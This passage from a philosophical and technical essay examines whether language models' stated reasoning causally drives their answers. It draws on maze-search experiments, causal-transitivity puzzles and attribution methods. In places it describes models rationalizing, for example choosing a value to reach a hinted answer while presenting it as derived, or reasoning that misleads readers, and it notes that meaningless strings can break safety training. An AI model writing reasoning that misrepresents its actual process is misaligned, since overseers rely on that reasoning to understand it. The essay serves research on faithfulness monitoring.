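The best-known argument that meaning is dispensable comes from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Before each path, the training examples included a log from A\*, a standard search algorithm. The log listed the cells A\* had examined and their estimated distances from the goal. Unlike English reasoning, such a log has an exact meaning, and a program can check every entry.

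They then shuffled the logs, so that each maze kept its own correct path but came with the log of a search through a different maze. If the logs had helped by teaching the model to search, shuffling them should have made them useless. The table gives the percentage of mazes each model solved.

| Mazes used in training | Logs used in training | Solved, same kind of maze | Solved, cave-like mazes unlike those in training |
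|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | none | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Without loops | correct | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Without loops | shuffled | 83.3 | 11.7 |
| With loops | correct | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| With loops | shuffled | 89.1 | 95.4 |

The models trained on shuffled logs never produced a valid log. Even the models trained on correct logs sometimes reached a correct path after an invalid log, and did so more often on harder mazes. In a separate experiment, 87.9% of correct paths came with valid logs on mazes of familiar difficulty, but only 51.8% did on the hardest mazes. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions could also make valid logs less common among those solutions. After this training, one model solved 89.1% of its mazes, up from 56.2%, but the share of its correct solutions with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

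Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the benefit of intermediate tokens doesn't come from their apparent meaning. They suggest that the tokens may work like an addition to the prompt that happens to make success more likely, much as meaningless strings can break a model's safety training. In their view, the tokens may have a meaning that people can interpret, but they need not. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same group, criticises other researchers for reading more into the tokens, for example by treating "aha" in DeepSeek-R1's output as a moment of insight.

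The experiment shows that a model can do well after writing a text whose meaning is irrelevant to the problem, but not that meaning is irrelevant in models trained on correct logs. Two models can be equally good at a task for different reasons, and only one of them may be using what it writes. To find out whether a model trained on correct logs uses them, a researcher would have to change an entry in its log while it is working and see whether the path changes to match.

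The distinction between what causes a text and what the text causes also applies to training. Training on the logs changed the models' weights, but the logs that the models later wrote may or may not have affected the paths they gave as answers. Shuffled logs could have helped during training without helping when the models answered. Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledge that the shuffled logs kept the right form and some general information about mazes. Writing logs could also have given the models extra computation, as writing dots does.

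Their test of validity is also strict, since one illegal entry makes a whole log invalid. A log with an error in an irrelevant part of the maze might still contain the information that the model used. As they shuffled a larger share of the logs, accuracy fell and then recovered. They infer that consistency matters more than correct meaning. But when a model is trained on a mixture, nothing indicates in advance which logs are reliable, so it may have learned to use neither kind well.

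Later experiments on different models and tasks give evidence for the other side. In Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's experiment with invented words, changing Qwen3-4B's internal record of a written result usually made the model give the answer that followed from the changed result. This is hard to explain if the written results only gave the model extra room for computation.

### If the network only processes tokens

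A sceptic can object that meaning has no effect in a computer. The network receives numbers that stand for tokens and multiplies them by its weights. The same tokens and weights give the same probabilities, whatever anyone thinks the tokens mean. So the content of the text seems to cause nothing, like the beliefs and desires in Kim's exclusion argument. *Content and causation* lists the usual options for minds: thoughts have no physical effects, thoughts are identical with something physical, or actions have two sufficient causes.

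Interventionists start from a different idea of explanation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, hold that to explain something is to identify what made a difference to it and what would have happened otherwise. A network carries out a simpler computation if interventions on the two match up. In their notation,

$$\tau(\mathsf{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathsf{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

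where L is the detailed system, H is the simpler computation, i is an intervention on the details, ω translates that intervention into the simpler terms, and τ translates the resulting state. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same outcome as translating the change and then running the simpler computation.

For the triangle, the simpler computation is perimeter = 5 + 12 + h, where h is the length given for the hypotenuse. Setting h to 16 gives 33. If changing the internal state that represents h to the state for 16 makes the network answer 33, this is evidence that the network uses the represented length.

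Different details can also have the same meaning. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network in which two units show whether two inputs match. If the inputs differ, the units may read 1 and 0 or 0 and 1, depending on which input is larger, but the rest of the network uses only the sum of the two readings. The description "the inputs differ" therefore includes exactly what affects the later computation, while the full list of values also includes which input is larger, which has no effect.

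An experimenter can even change what a step means without changing its wording. For example, an earlier line could define k as either 13 or 16 before the step "the hypotenuse is k". If the model answers 30 in the first case and 33 in the second, the same words have contributed differently because they meant something different.

Changing the earlier line also changes the form of the whole input, as a sceptic will point out. No experiment can avoid this, since the same model with exactly the same input always computes the same probabilities. But if that made the line's meaning irrelevant, the soprano's pitch would be irrelevant too, and the pitch does explain why the glass broke, even though nobody can change a sound's pitch without changing how the air moves. A fair test would check whether different forms with the same meaning have the same effect, and whether different meanings have different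 effects.

Brauer and colleagues came close to varying content while holding the visible text fixed. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and put 100 dots after each question. They then copied what the network had stored at the dots for the first question into its run on the second. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th on the model's list of likely next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. For the systems of equations, similar copying changed the answer in 34.7% of cases but produced the first question's answer in only 6.4%. So the stored values influenced the answer, though often by corrupting it. The second question was still in the input, which may have limited the effect.

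The content that mattered in this experiment was in the network's internal state, and a person who read only the dots would have known nothing about it. An intervention can therefore show that some content is causally relevant without showing that it is the content a reader takes from the text. Geiger and colleagues also warn that if researchers may choose any translation between network and computation, they can find far too many representations in a system.

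Some aspects of meaning will fail the test even in a perfectly honest model. If the triangle is a particular flower bed in Leeds, the 13 refers to one side of that flower bed, but the model would compute the same answer for an identical one in York. The answer only has to depend on the part of the meaning that the reasoning relies on, which here is that the longest side is 13 cm.

### Relevant content and other causes

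Stated reasoning is faithful, then, only if its content is causally relevant to the answer, which requires more than the text being a cause. This requirement is independent of the sole-cause requirement, because stated reasoning can meet both, either one alone, or neither.

| | The text is the only route from prompt to answer | The prompt also affects the answer directly |
|---|---|---|
| **Content is relevant** | An interpreter runs code that compares the density of an apple with that of water | A model uses the written 13 and silently adds 5 and 12 |
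| **Content is irrelevant** | A model that can no longer see the prompt answers yes or no according to whether its text opens with "First" or "To begin" | Dots help a model that can still see the question |

Measuring how much influence bypassed the text therefore doesn't show whether the model meant what it wrote.

The requirement should apply only to reasoning that a model presents as its way of reaching the answer. An explanation written afterwards can describe the process correctly, as Siegel and colleagues pointed out, even though neither its words nor its meaning caused the answer.

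Relevance is also too weak by itself. Suppose training has taught a model to argue for one option and then choose the other. Its answer depends entirely on what its argument means, since a different argument would lead to a different choice, but anyone who took the argument at face value would misunderstand the model. The answer has to depend on the content in the way the text presents. If the 13 becomes 16, the answer should become 33, not just some other number, unless the model notices the error and corrects it openly. Even when the answer does depend on the content in this way, the text may leave out an important cause, such as a hint that led the model to distort its calculation.

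A passage can also be faithful even if it contains words whose content doesn't affect the answer. "Let me think about this carefully" may give a model a little more computation, as dots do, but no reader would mistake it for a reason. Pfau and colleagues make a similar distinction when they describe intermediate tokens as uninformative at best and misleading at worst. A row of dots is merely uninformative, while a log of a search through the wrong maze is misleading because it looks like a record of how the model found the path.

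## Whether causation carries through a chain of steps

In the triangle solution, the model writes that 25 + 144 = 169, then that the hypotenuse is 13, and then that the perimeter is 30. Most readers will assume that the 169 helped cause the 30, because the 169 led to the 13 and the 13 led to the 30. This assumes that causation is transitive, meaning that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. McHugh (2020) quotes Ned Hall's remark in *Analysing Causation* that transitivity seems to many people "a bedrock datum". But philosophers have found apparent counterexamples, including one that closely resembles a case where a model makes a mistake and then corrects it.

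### Why Lewis made causation transitive

In David Lewis's 1973 theory, causation is transitive by definition, so a cause of a cause is always a cause. Lewis defined dependence by the but-for test, under which one event depends on another if it wouldn't have occurred without the other. As Halpern and Pearl describe the theory, one event causes another if a chain of events links them and each event in the chain directly depends on the one before. An event can therefore cause a later one that doesn't depend on it.

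Lewis introduced the chain to handle preemption. When the model uses the written 13 but has its memory of the answer as a backup, its answer of 30 doesn't depend on the written step. But the answer does depend on an event in between, the network's use of the written 13. By the time this happens, the step is already in the text, so the memory stays inactive, and if something blocked the network from using the 13 at that point, the model wouldn't answer 30. The network's use of the 13 depends in turn on the written step. The chain therefore correctly makes the step a cause, even though the answer doesn't depend on it.

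### The boulder and the dog

A boulder breaks loose and rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. He wouldn't have ducked without the boulder, and he would have died if he hadn't ducked. If causation is transitive, the boulder helped cause his survival, which is hard to accept because the boulder threatened his life. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) gives the usual verdict, that the boulder caused him to duck and ducking caused him to survive, but the boulder didn't cause him to survive.

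Michael McDermott published another example in 1995. A man plans to set off a bomb, but the day before, a dog bites off his right forefinger. He presses the button with his left forefinger instead, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused him to press with his left hand, and the pressing caused the explosion. Yet the bite doesn't seem to have caused the explosion, because he would have pressed the button anyway.

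The dog bite has a counterpart in stated reasoning. Suppose a model begins by writing that it will place the triangle on a grid and use the distance formula. This plan leads it to write "the distance is 13", and it uses that line to reach 30. Without the plan, it would have used Pythagoras and still written 13. The plan affected the form of the line and the line affected the answer, but the plan made no difference to the answer.

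According to *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), Lewis still defended the transitivity of causation in 2000, and Hitchcock argued against it in 2001. But even philosophers who reject transitivity as a general principle accept it for simple chains in which the final effect depends on the first cause. So if the 30 depends on the 169 through the 13, both sides would agree that the 169 was a cause of the 30. They disagree about chains in which each event causes the next but the last doesn't depend on the first.

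### An error that leads to a right answer

Suppose the model writes that the hypotenuse is 16 and that 5 + 12 + 16 = 33. It then writes, "Wait, 16 squared is 256, not 169, so the hypotenuse is 13," and answers 30. Let E be the error about the hypotenuse, C the correction and A the right answer, each with the value 1 if it occurs. Assume that the model writes the correction only if it has made the error, and that it answers wrongly only if it makes the error and leaves it uncorrected:

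$$C = E, \qquad A = (\neg E) \vee C$$

The second equation gives these results:

| | Correction present | Correction absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Error present** | right answer | wrong answer |
| **Error absent** | right answer | right answer |

In the actual run, the model makes the error, corrects it and gives the right answer, so E, C and A are all 1. The correction depends on the error, and the right answer depends on the correction, so on Lewis's 1973 theory the error helped cause the right answer. On the but-for test it did not, because without the error there would be nothing to correct and the answer would still be right.

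Halpern's modified definition gives the same result as the but-for test here. The only other variable a tester can hold at its actual value is C, the correction, and if she keeps it and removes the error, the answer is still right.

This seems the better verdict, because when a student makes a slip and fixes it, the slip isn't the reason they get the right answer. The text can still be faithful even though it contains the error, because it presents the 16 as a mistake, and a reader who believes the text won't think that the 16 supports the 30.

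But the same equations, with different letters, describe the preemption case. Let S be the written 13 and D the network's use of it. Then D = S, and A = (NOT S) OR D because the memory takes over when the step is missing. Yet we want the first event in the chain to count as a cause only in the preemption case. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, report that philosophers have found other pairs of cases with matching equations and different intuitive verdicts. They conclude that no definition of actual causation can rely on the equations alone.

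Adding variables doesn't reliably separate the two cases. In the preemption case, Halpern's modified definition gives the right result once the causal model includes a variable for whether the memory took over. But suppose we also add a variable to the error case for whether the text contains "5 + 12 + 16 = 33", then hold that line in place and delete "the hypotenuse is 16". If the model corrects the mistake only when the line that introduced it is present, it now leaves the 33 uncorrected. The definition then counts the error as a cause of the right answer, even though we only added a variable to describe the same run.

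Halpern and Hitchcock describe the remedy of considering only situations at least as normal as the actual one. A solution that adds a 16 for no reason is arguably less normal than one with an ordinary slip, so the tester cannot use it. They admit that whoever builds the causal model must then defend a judgement about what is normal as well as a choice of variables.

An experimenter can also distinguish the cases by changing a step's content instead of deleting the step. If a model uses the hypotenuse step, changing the 13 to 16 should change its answer to 33. If the model makes a slip and corrects it, changing the slip from 16 to 17 should leave the answer at 30. Variables that record only whether a step is present can't represent this difference.

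### What other theories say about the error

In "Causation and the Price of Transitivity" (2000), Hall keeps transitivity but gives up the principle that whatever an event depends on is a cause of it. He later distinguished dependence from production, the process by which one event brings about another. The boulder produces the ducking, through the light that reaches the hiker's eyes, but the ducking doesn't produce his survival. It only prevents a collision that would have killed him. The chain of production stops at the ducking, so transitivity doesn't imply that the boulder produced his survival.

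Under Hall's distinction, whether the error step is a cause of the right answer depends on what the correction does. If the correction supplies a 13 that the network then adds to 5 and 12, production arguably runs from the error through the correction to the answer. Anyone who keeps transitivity must then count the error as a cause of the right answer. If the correction is only "ignore that" and the model takes the 13 from an earlier line, the correction removes an obstacle, and the error isn't a cause in the sense of production.

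Hitchcock gives up transitivity and looks at each causal path separately. A path is active if the effect depends on the cause when the tester holds everything off that path at its actual value. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) explains that Halpern's modified definition can also treat paths this way. For example, if someone's gender affects a loan decision in two ways, a tester can hold one fixed and examine the other.

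The error can affect the answer directly, by spoiling the sum, or indirectly, through the correction. To test the direct path, we remove the error and keep the correction, and the answer stays right. To test the indirect path, we remove the error and let the correction disappear with it, and the answer again stays right. Neither path is active, so the error isn't a cause. But the same addition as before can overturn this result, because holding the "33" line in place makes the indirect path active.

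The philosopher L. A. Paul keeps causation transitive by making causes more specific. On her view, causes and effects are aspects of events, such as the left-handedness of a pressing. The bite caused the pressing to be left-handed, but the explosion happened because there was a pressing at all. The two causal claims don't share a middle term, so transitivity doesn't apply. Her view works well for the model that planned to use the distance formula. The plan affected the form of the model's next line, but the answer depended only on the 13 in that line.

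Aspects help less with the boulder, because it caused the very part of the ducking that saved the hiker, moving his head out of the way. Whether they help with the error depends on how we divide the reasoning into events. If the model was going to state the right length at some point anyway, the error affected only when and how it did so. If the correction is an extra event that exists only because of the error, then the error caused the correction to contain the 13. *Transitivity and the Ontology of Causation* raises the more general objection that the relevant aspects have to be highly disjunctive, such as pressing with one finger or another, and that disjunctive conditions tend to weaken causal connections.

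Halpern, in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, takes a more practical approach and looks for natural conditions under which the principle does hold. Suppose Y depends on X, and Z depends on Y, both by the but-for test. Z is then sure to depend on X if:

- for every value Y could have, some value of X would bring it about, and
- every path from X to Z passes through Y.

This is easy to prove. Since Z depends on Y, some other value of Y would prevent Z, and some value of X would produce that value of Y. X has no other path to Z that could offset the change in Y, so setting X to that value would prevent Z.

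The dog bite violates the first condition, because it affects only which hand the man uses to press the button, and the explosion would be prevented only if he didn't press it. The boulder violates the second, because it can affect the hiker's survival directly by hitting him. The error does too, because it can affect the answer directly by making the sum wrong. On this approach, we can't infer that the error caused the right answer just because it caused the correction.

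The condition about paths is complete mediation, applied to one step in the chain. So complete mediation is useful even if stated reasoning can be faithful without it. When it holds, and the earlier step controls the later one fully enough, a researcher can confirm two links separately and infer that the first step affects the last. If another path bypasses the middle step, she has to test that connection directly.

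### When a hint shapes the reasoning

A hint can lead a model to write reasoning that then leads it to the hinted answer. This reasoning is a rationalization if the model wrote it to fit an answer it already favoured, but it is also an intermediate cause if it then helped produce that answer. In the trigonometry problem that Lindsey and colleagues traced, the model chose a cosine of 0.8 because that value would give the suggested answer of 4. It may then have used the written 0.8 to calculate the 4.

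Zaman and Srivastava tend to treat rationalization and reasoning that influences the answer as alternatives. They take the metadata hint's larger direct effect as a sign that revealing the answer encourages rationalization, and the black squares' larger indirect effect as a sign that the reasoning was a meaningful intermediate step in the decision. But a large direct effect shows only that the hint can change the answer without changing the reasoning. The reasoning written under the hint may still have had an effect. A large indirect effect does show that the reasoning influenced the answer, but the model may have chosen that reasoning because it already favoured the hinted option.

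Zaman and Srivastava also looked for traces of the hint inside the models as they wrote reasoning that never mentioned it. They used the logit lens, which translates activity in a model's intermediate layers into likely output words. Hint-related words appeared near the word "answer", near contrasts such as "however", and at the start of numbered steps. In Llama-3.2-3B, the signal for the professor's opinion peaked between layers 20 and 25. They suggest that the early traces may show the hint shaping the explanation's structure. That would fit the link from hint to reasoning, but the method doesn't test whether these traces affected what the model wrote.

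The indirect effect is better evidence about the whole path. A researcher measures it with the hint removed from the prompt, so only the reasoning can carry the hint's influence. If the hinted answer becomes more likely, the hint's influence travels through the reasoning, and the researcher doesn't need transitivity to infer this. Confirming that both links exist isn't enough, because the hint could change the reasoning in a way that makes the hinted answer less likely. A researcher who checked only the links might then wrongly conclude that the reasoning led the model to that answer.

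If the hint influences the answer through the reasoning, it is an earlier cause of the answer. That alone doesn't make the reasoning unfaithful, because every step has earlier causes and no step could be faithful if they were disqualifying. The written 13 came from the 169, which came from the legs in the prompt, and the model learned to take square roots in training. The 13 is acceptable because the text gives its true source, but the 0.8 is not, because the text presents it as the value of a cosine when the model chose it for the result it would give.

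Some hints only draw a model's attention to an option it had overlooked. If the model finds a good argument for that option, and would have rejected the option if the argument had failed, the argument helped decide the answer. The stated reasoning omits how the model came to consider the option, but is accurate about why the model accepted it. A researcher can test whether the argument mattered by hinting at bad options too. If the model accepts these as readily and writes equally confident arguments for them, the arguments probably didn't decide which option it chose.

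### Measuring the links between steps

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten hard maths problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. To measure a sentence's total effect on the answer, they had the model rewrite the rest of the solution 100 times, as Macar and colleagues did with the blackmail scenario. To measure the direct link between two sentences, they kept the text as it was, blocked the network's attention to the earlier sentence, and recorded how much this changed the probabilities of the words in the later one.

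Bogdan and colleagues also used rewriting to estimate the total effect of one sentence on another, and compared these estimates with the direct links. The average rank correlation was only 0.20, where 1 would be perfect agreement, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial, since rewriting is noisy and the two methods measure partly different things. Still, the direct links are a poor guide to how much a step matters overall.

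Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences stating a plan or reconsidering earlier work had larger total effects on the answer than sentences that calculated something. When they instead interrupted the model and made it answer at once, the calculations had the largest effects. They point out that an earlier sentence may already determine which calculation the model will do. In such chains, the earlier sentence affects the answer, even though the calculation looks more important to someone who considers only the last step.

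One of their problems produced a real case of error and correction. The model had to say how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20 bits. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero. In sentence 13 the model began to convert the number to decimal, which eventually gave 19. It then identified the conflict with 20, checked its arithmetic and explained the error.

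The direct links run from sentence 12, where the model decides to recheck the 20, to the conflict in sentence 43 and the explanation in sentence 66. Despite these links, pursuing the wrong idea seems to have made the right answer, 19, less likely. The model's chance of ending with that answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, and the model noticed the conflict only after it had calculated 19. This is one solution to one problem, and Bogdan and colleagues say they didn't formally examine error correction.

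Rewriting everything 100 times for each sentence is expensive. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, propose a cheaper method called AttriCoT. It removes one unit at a time, usually a sentence of the prompt or the reasoning, and leaves the later text as the model wrote it. It then computes how much less likely each later unit becomes. From these changes it estimates the coefficients in

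$$S_t = \sum_{s} \alpha_{s,t}\, I(x_s) + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\, I(y_\tau) + \gamma_t$$

where S_t is the average log probability of the tokens in output unit t, and I is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if it isn't. Each α is the influence of one unit of the prompt, each β is the influence of one earlier unit of the output, and γ is a constant.

Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four models and five datasets. They removed the units it ranked as most important for a later unit and measured how far the later unit's log probability fell. On GSM8K word problems, AttriCoT scored between 3% and 19% higher than the better of two versions of the attention-blocking method from *Thought Anchors*. On logic puzzles, the two methods scored nearly the same, and the older one was slightly ahead for one model. The comparison favours AttriCoT somewhat, because the test measures changes in log probability,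 which AttriCoT uses to produce its rankings.

Their results also suggest that later steps often draw directly on the prompt. The prompt's influence relative to earlier output started high, fell, then rose again, usually peaking between halfway and four-fifths of the way through. Wei and colleagues think the models go back to the question to check an answer they have reached, though they still plan to test this. If they are right, bypasses are common in stated reasoning, so the condition that every path pass through the intermediate step will often fail.

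### What readers think the links are

Readers infer how the steps of stated reasoning are linked from what the sentences say. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people infer these links correctly. They took solutions to 15 simple maths problems by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, removed one step at a time, and had the model regenerate a later step. If the new version meant something different, they counted the later step as dependent on the removed one. Then they asked 80 people with university degrees which of four earlier steps the later step depended on.

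The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Their accuracy was 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for Qwen3-32B. Taking the most popular choice on questions where at least half agreed raised accuracy only to 40%.

These scores are poor, but the test doesn't quite show that people misunderstand where a step comes from. In one example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later step is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option restates the problem, including the 60 metres. The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because removing it makes the model write something else. The model may well have taken the 60 from the restatement, but the prompt contains the number too, so removing the restatement makes no difference. As with the timetable and the guard, either source could have been enough,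 so a participant who chose the restatement may have identified a real cause even though the test marks that choice wrong.

Another question has the same structure as the dog bite example. To work out 25% of 16 students, the model writes, "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." If Levy and colleagues remove the step "Let me calculate 25% of 16," the model instead begins, "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25..." The removed step therefore affects which method the model uses, but both methods give 4 if the model carries them out correctly. The link between the steps is real by their definition, but it probably makes no difference to the answer.

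Their test also leaves out the link between a step and the one immediately before it, because if they removed the earlier step, the model would write it again. In the triangle solution, the test couldn't examine whether the 13 led directly to the 30, which is the link most readers would care about.

### From single links to the whole chain

In the error example, a map can report every link correctly and still give the wrong total. Score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and remove one step at a time from the actual run. Removing the error while keeping the correction changes nothing, so the direct link from error to answer scores 0. Removing the correction while keeping the error makes the answer wrong, so that link scores 1. The link from error to correction also scores 1. In a linear model, the total effect is the direct effect plus the product of the links along the other path:

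$$0 + 1 \times 1 = 1$$

But the true total effect of the error on the right answer is 0, because the model would also have answered correctly without it. The calculation fails because the error's direct effect is harmful only when the correction is missing, and a single coefficient can't represent an effect that varies in this way. Wei and colleagues don't add up their scores like this, and they list the limited expressiveness of linear equations as a weakness of their method.

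Averages can also mislead when the links in a chain hold in different problems. Suppose that in 50 of 100 problems, step 1 determines step 2, but step 2 has no effect on the answer. In the other 50, step 2 determines the answer, but step 1 has no effect on step 2. Each link holds in half the problems, but the two never hold in the same problem, so step 1 never affects an answer.

Even when influence carries through a chain, it can weaken along the way. Suppose step 1 raises the probability of step 2 by 20 percentage points, step 2 raises the probability of the answer by 20 points, and step 1 has no other path to the answer. Step 1 then raises the probability of the answer by only 4 points (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). A third link of the same strength would reduce the effect to 0.8 points. *Graded Causation and Defaults* describes a related view from Moore, who argued in 2009 that causation comes in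 degrees and can weaken along a chain. A reader could therefore be right about every link in a long piece of reasoning and still overestimate how much the first step affected the answer.

To find out whether an early step affected the answer, a researcher has to change that step, let the model rewrite everything after it, and compare the answers over many runs. In the triangle solution, she could change 169 to 196. If the model uses its text at each stage, it should write that the hypotenuse is 14 and the perimeter is 31. As in the experiment with invented words, this specific wrong answer would be better evidence than just any different answer.

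She could then keep the 196 but put "the hypotenuse is 13" back before the model adds up the sides. If the answer returns to 30, the 196 probably affected it through the hypotenuse step. If the model still answers 31, the 196 also affects the answer without going through that step.

The test works only if the model doesn't correct the changed number. If it writes that 25 + 144 is 169, not 196, she has created another error followed by a correction, and the 30 that follows gives her no evidence about whether the model used the original 169.
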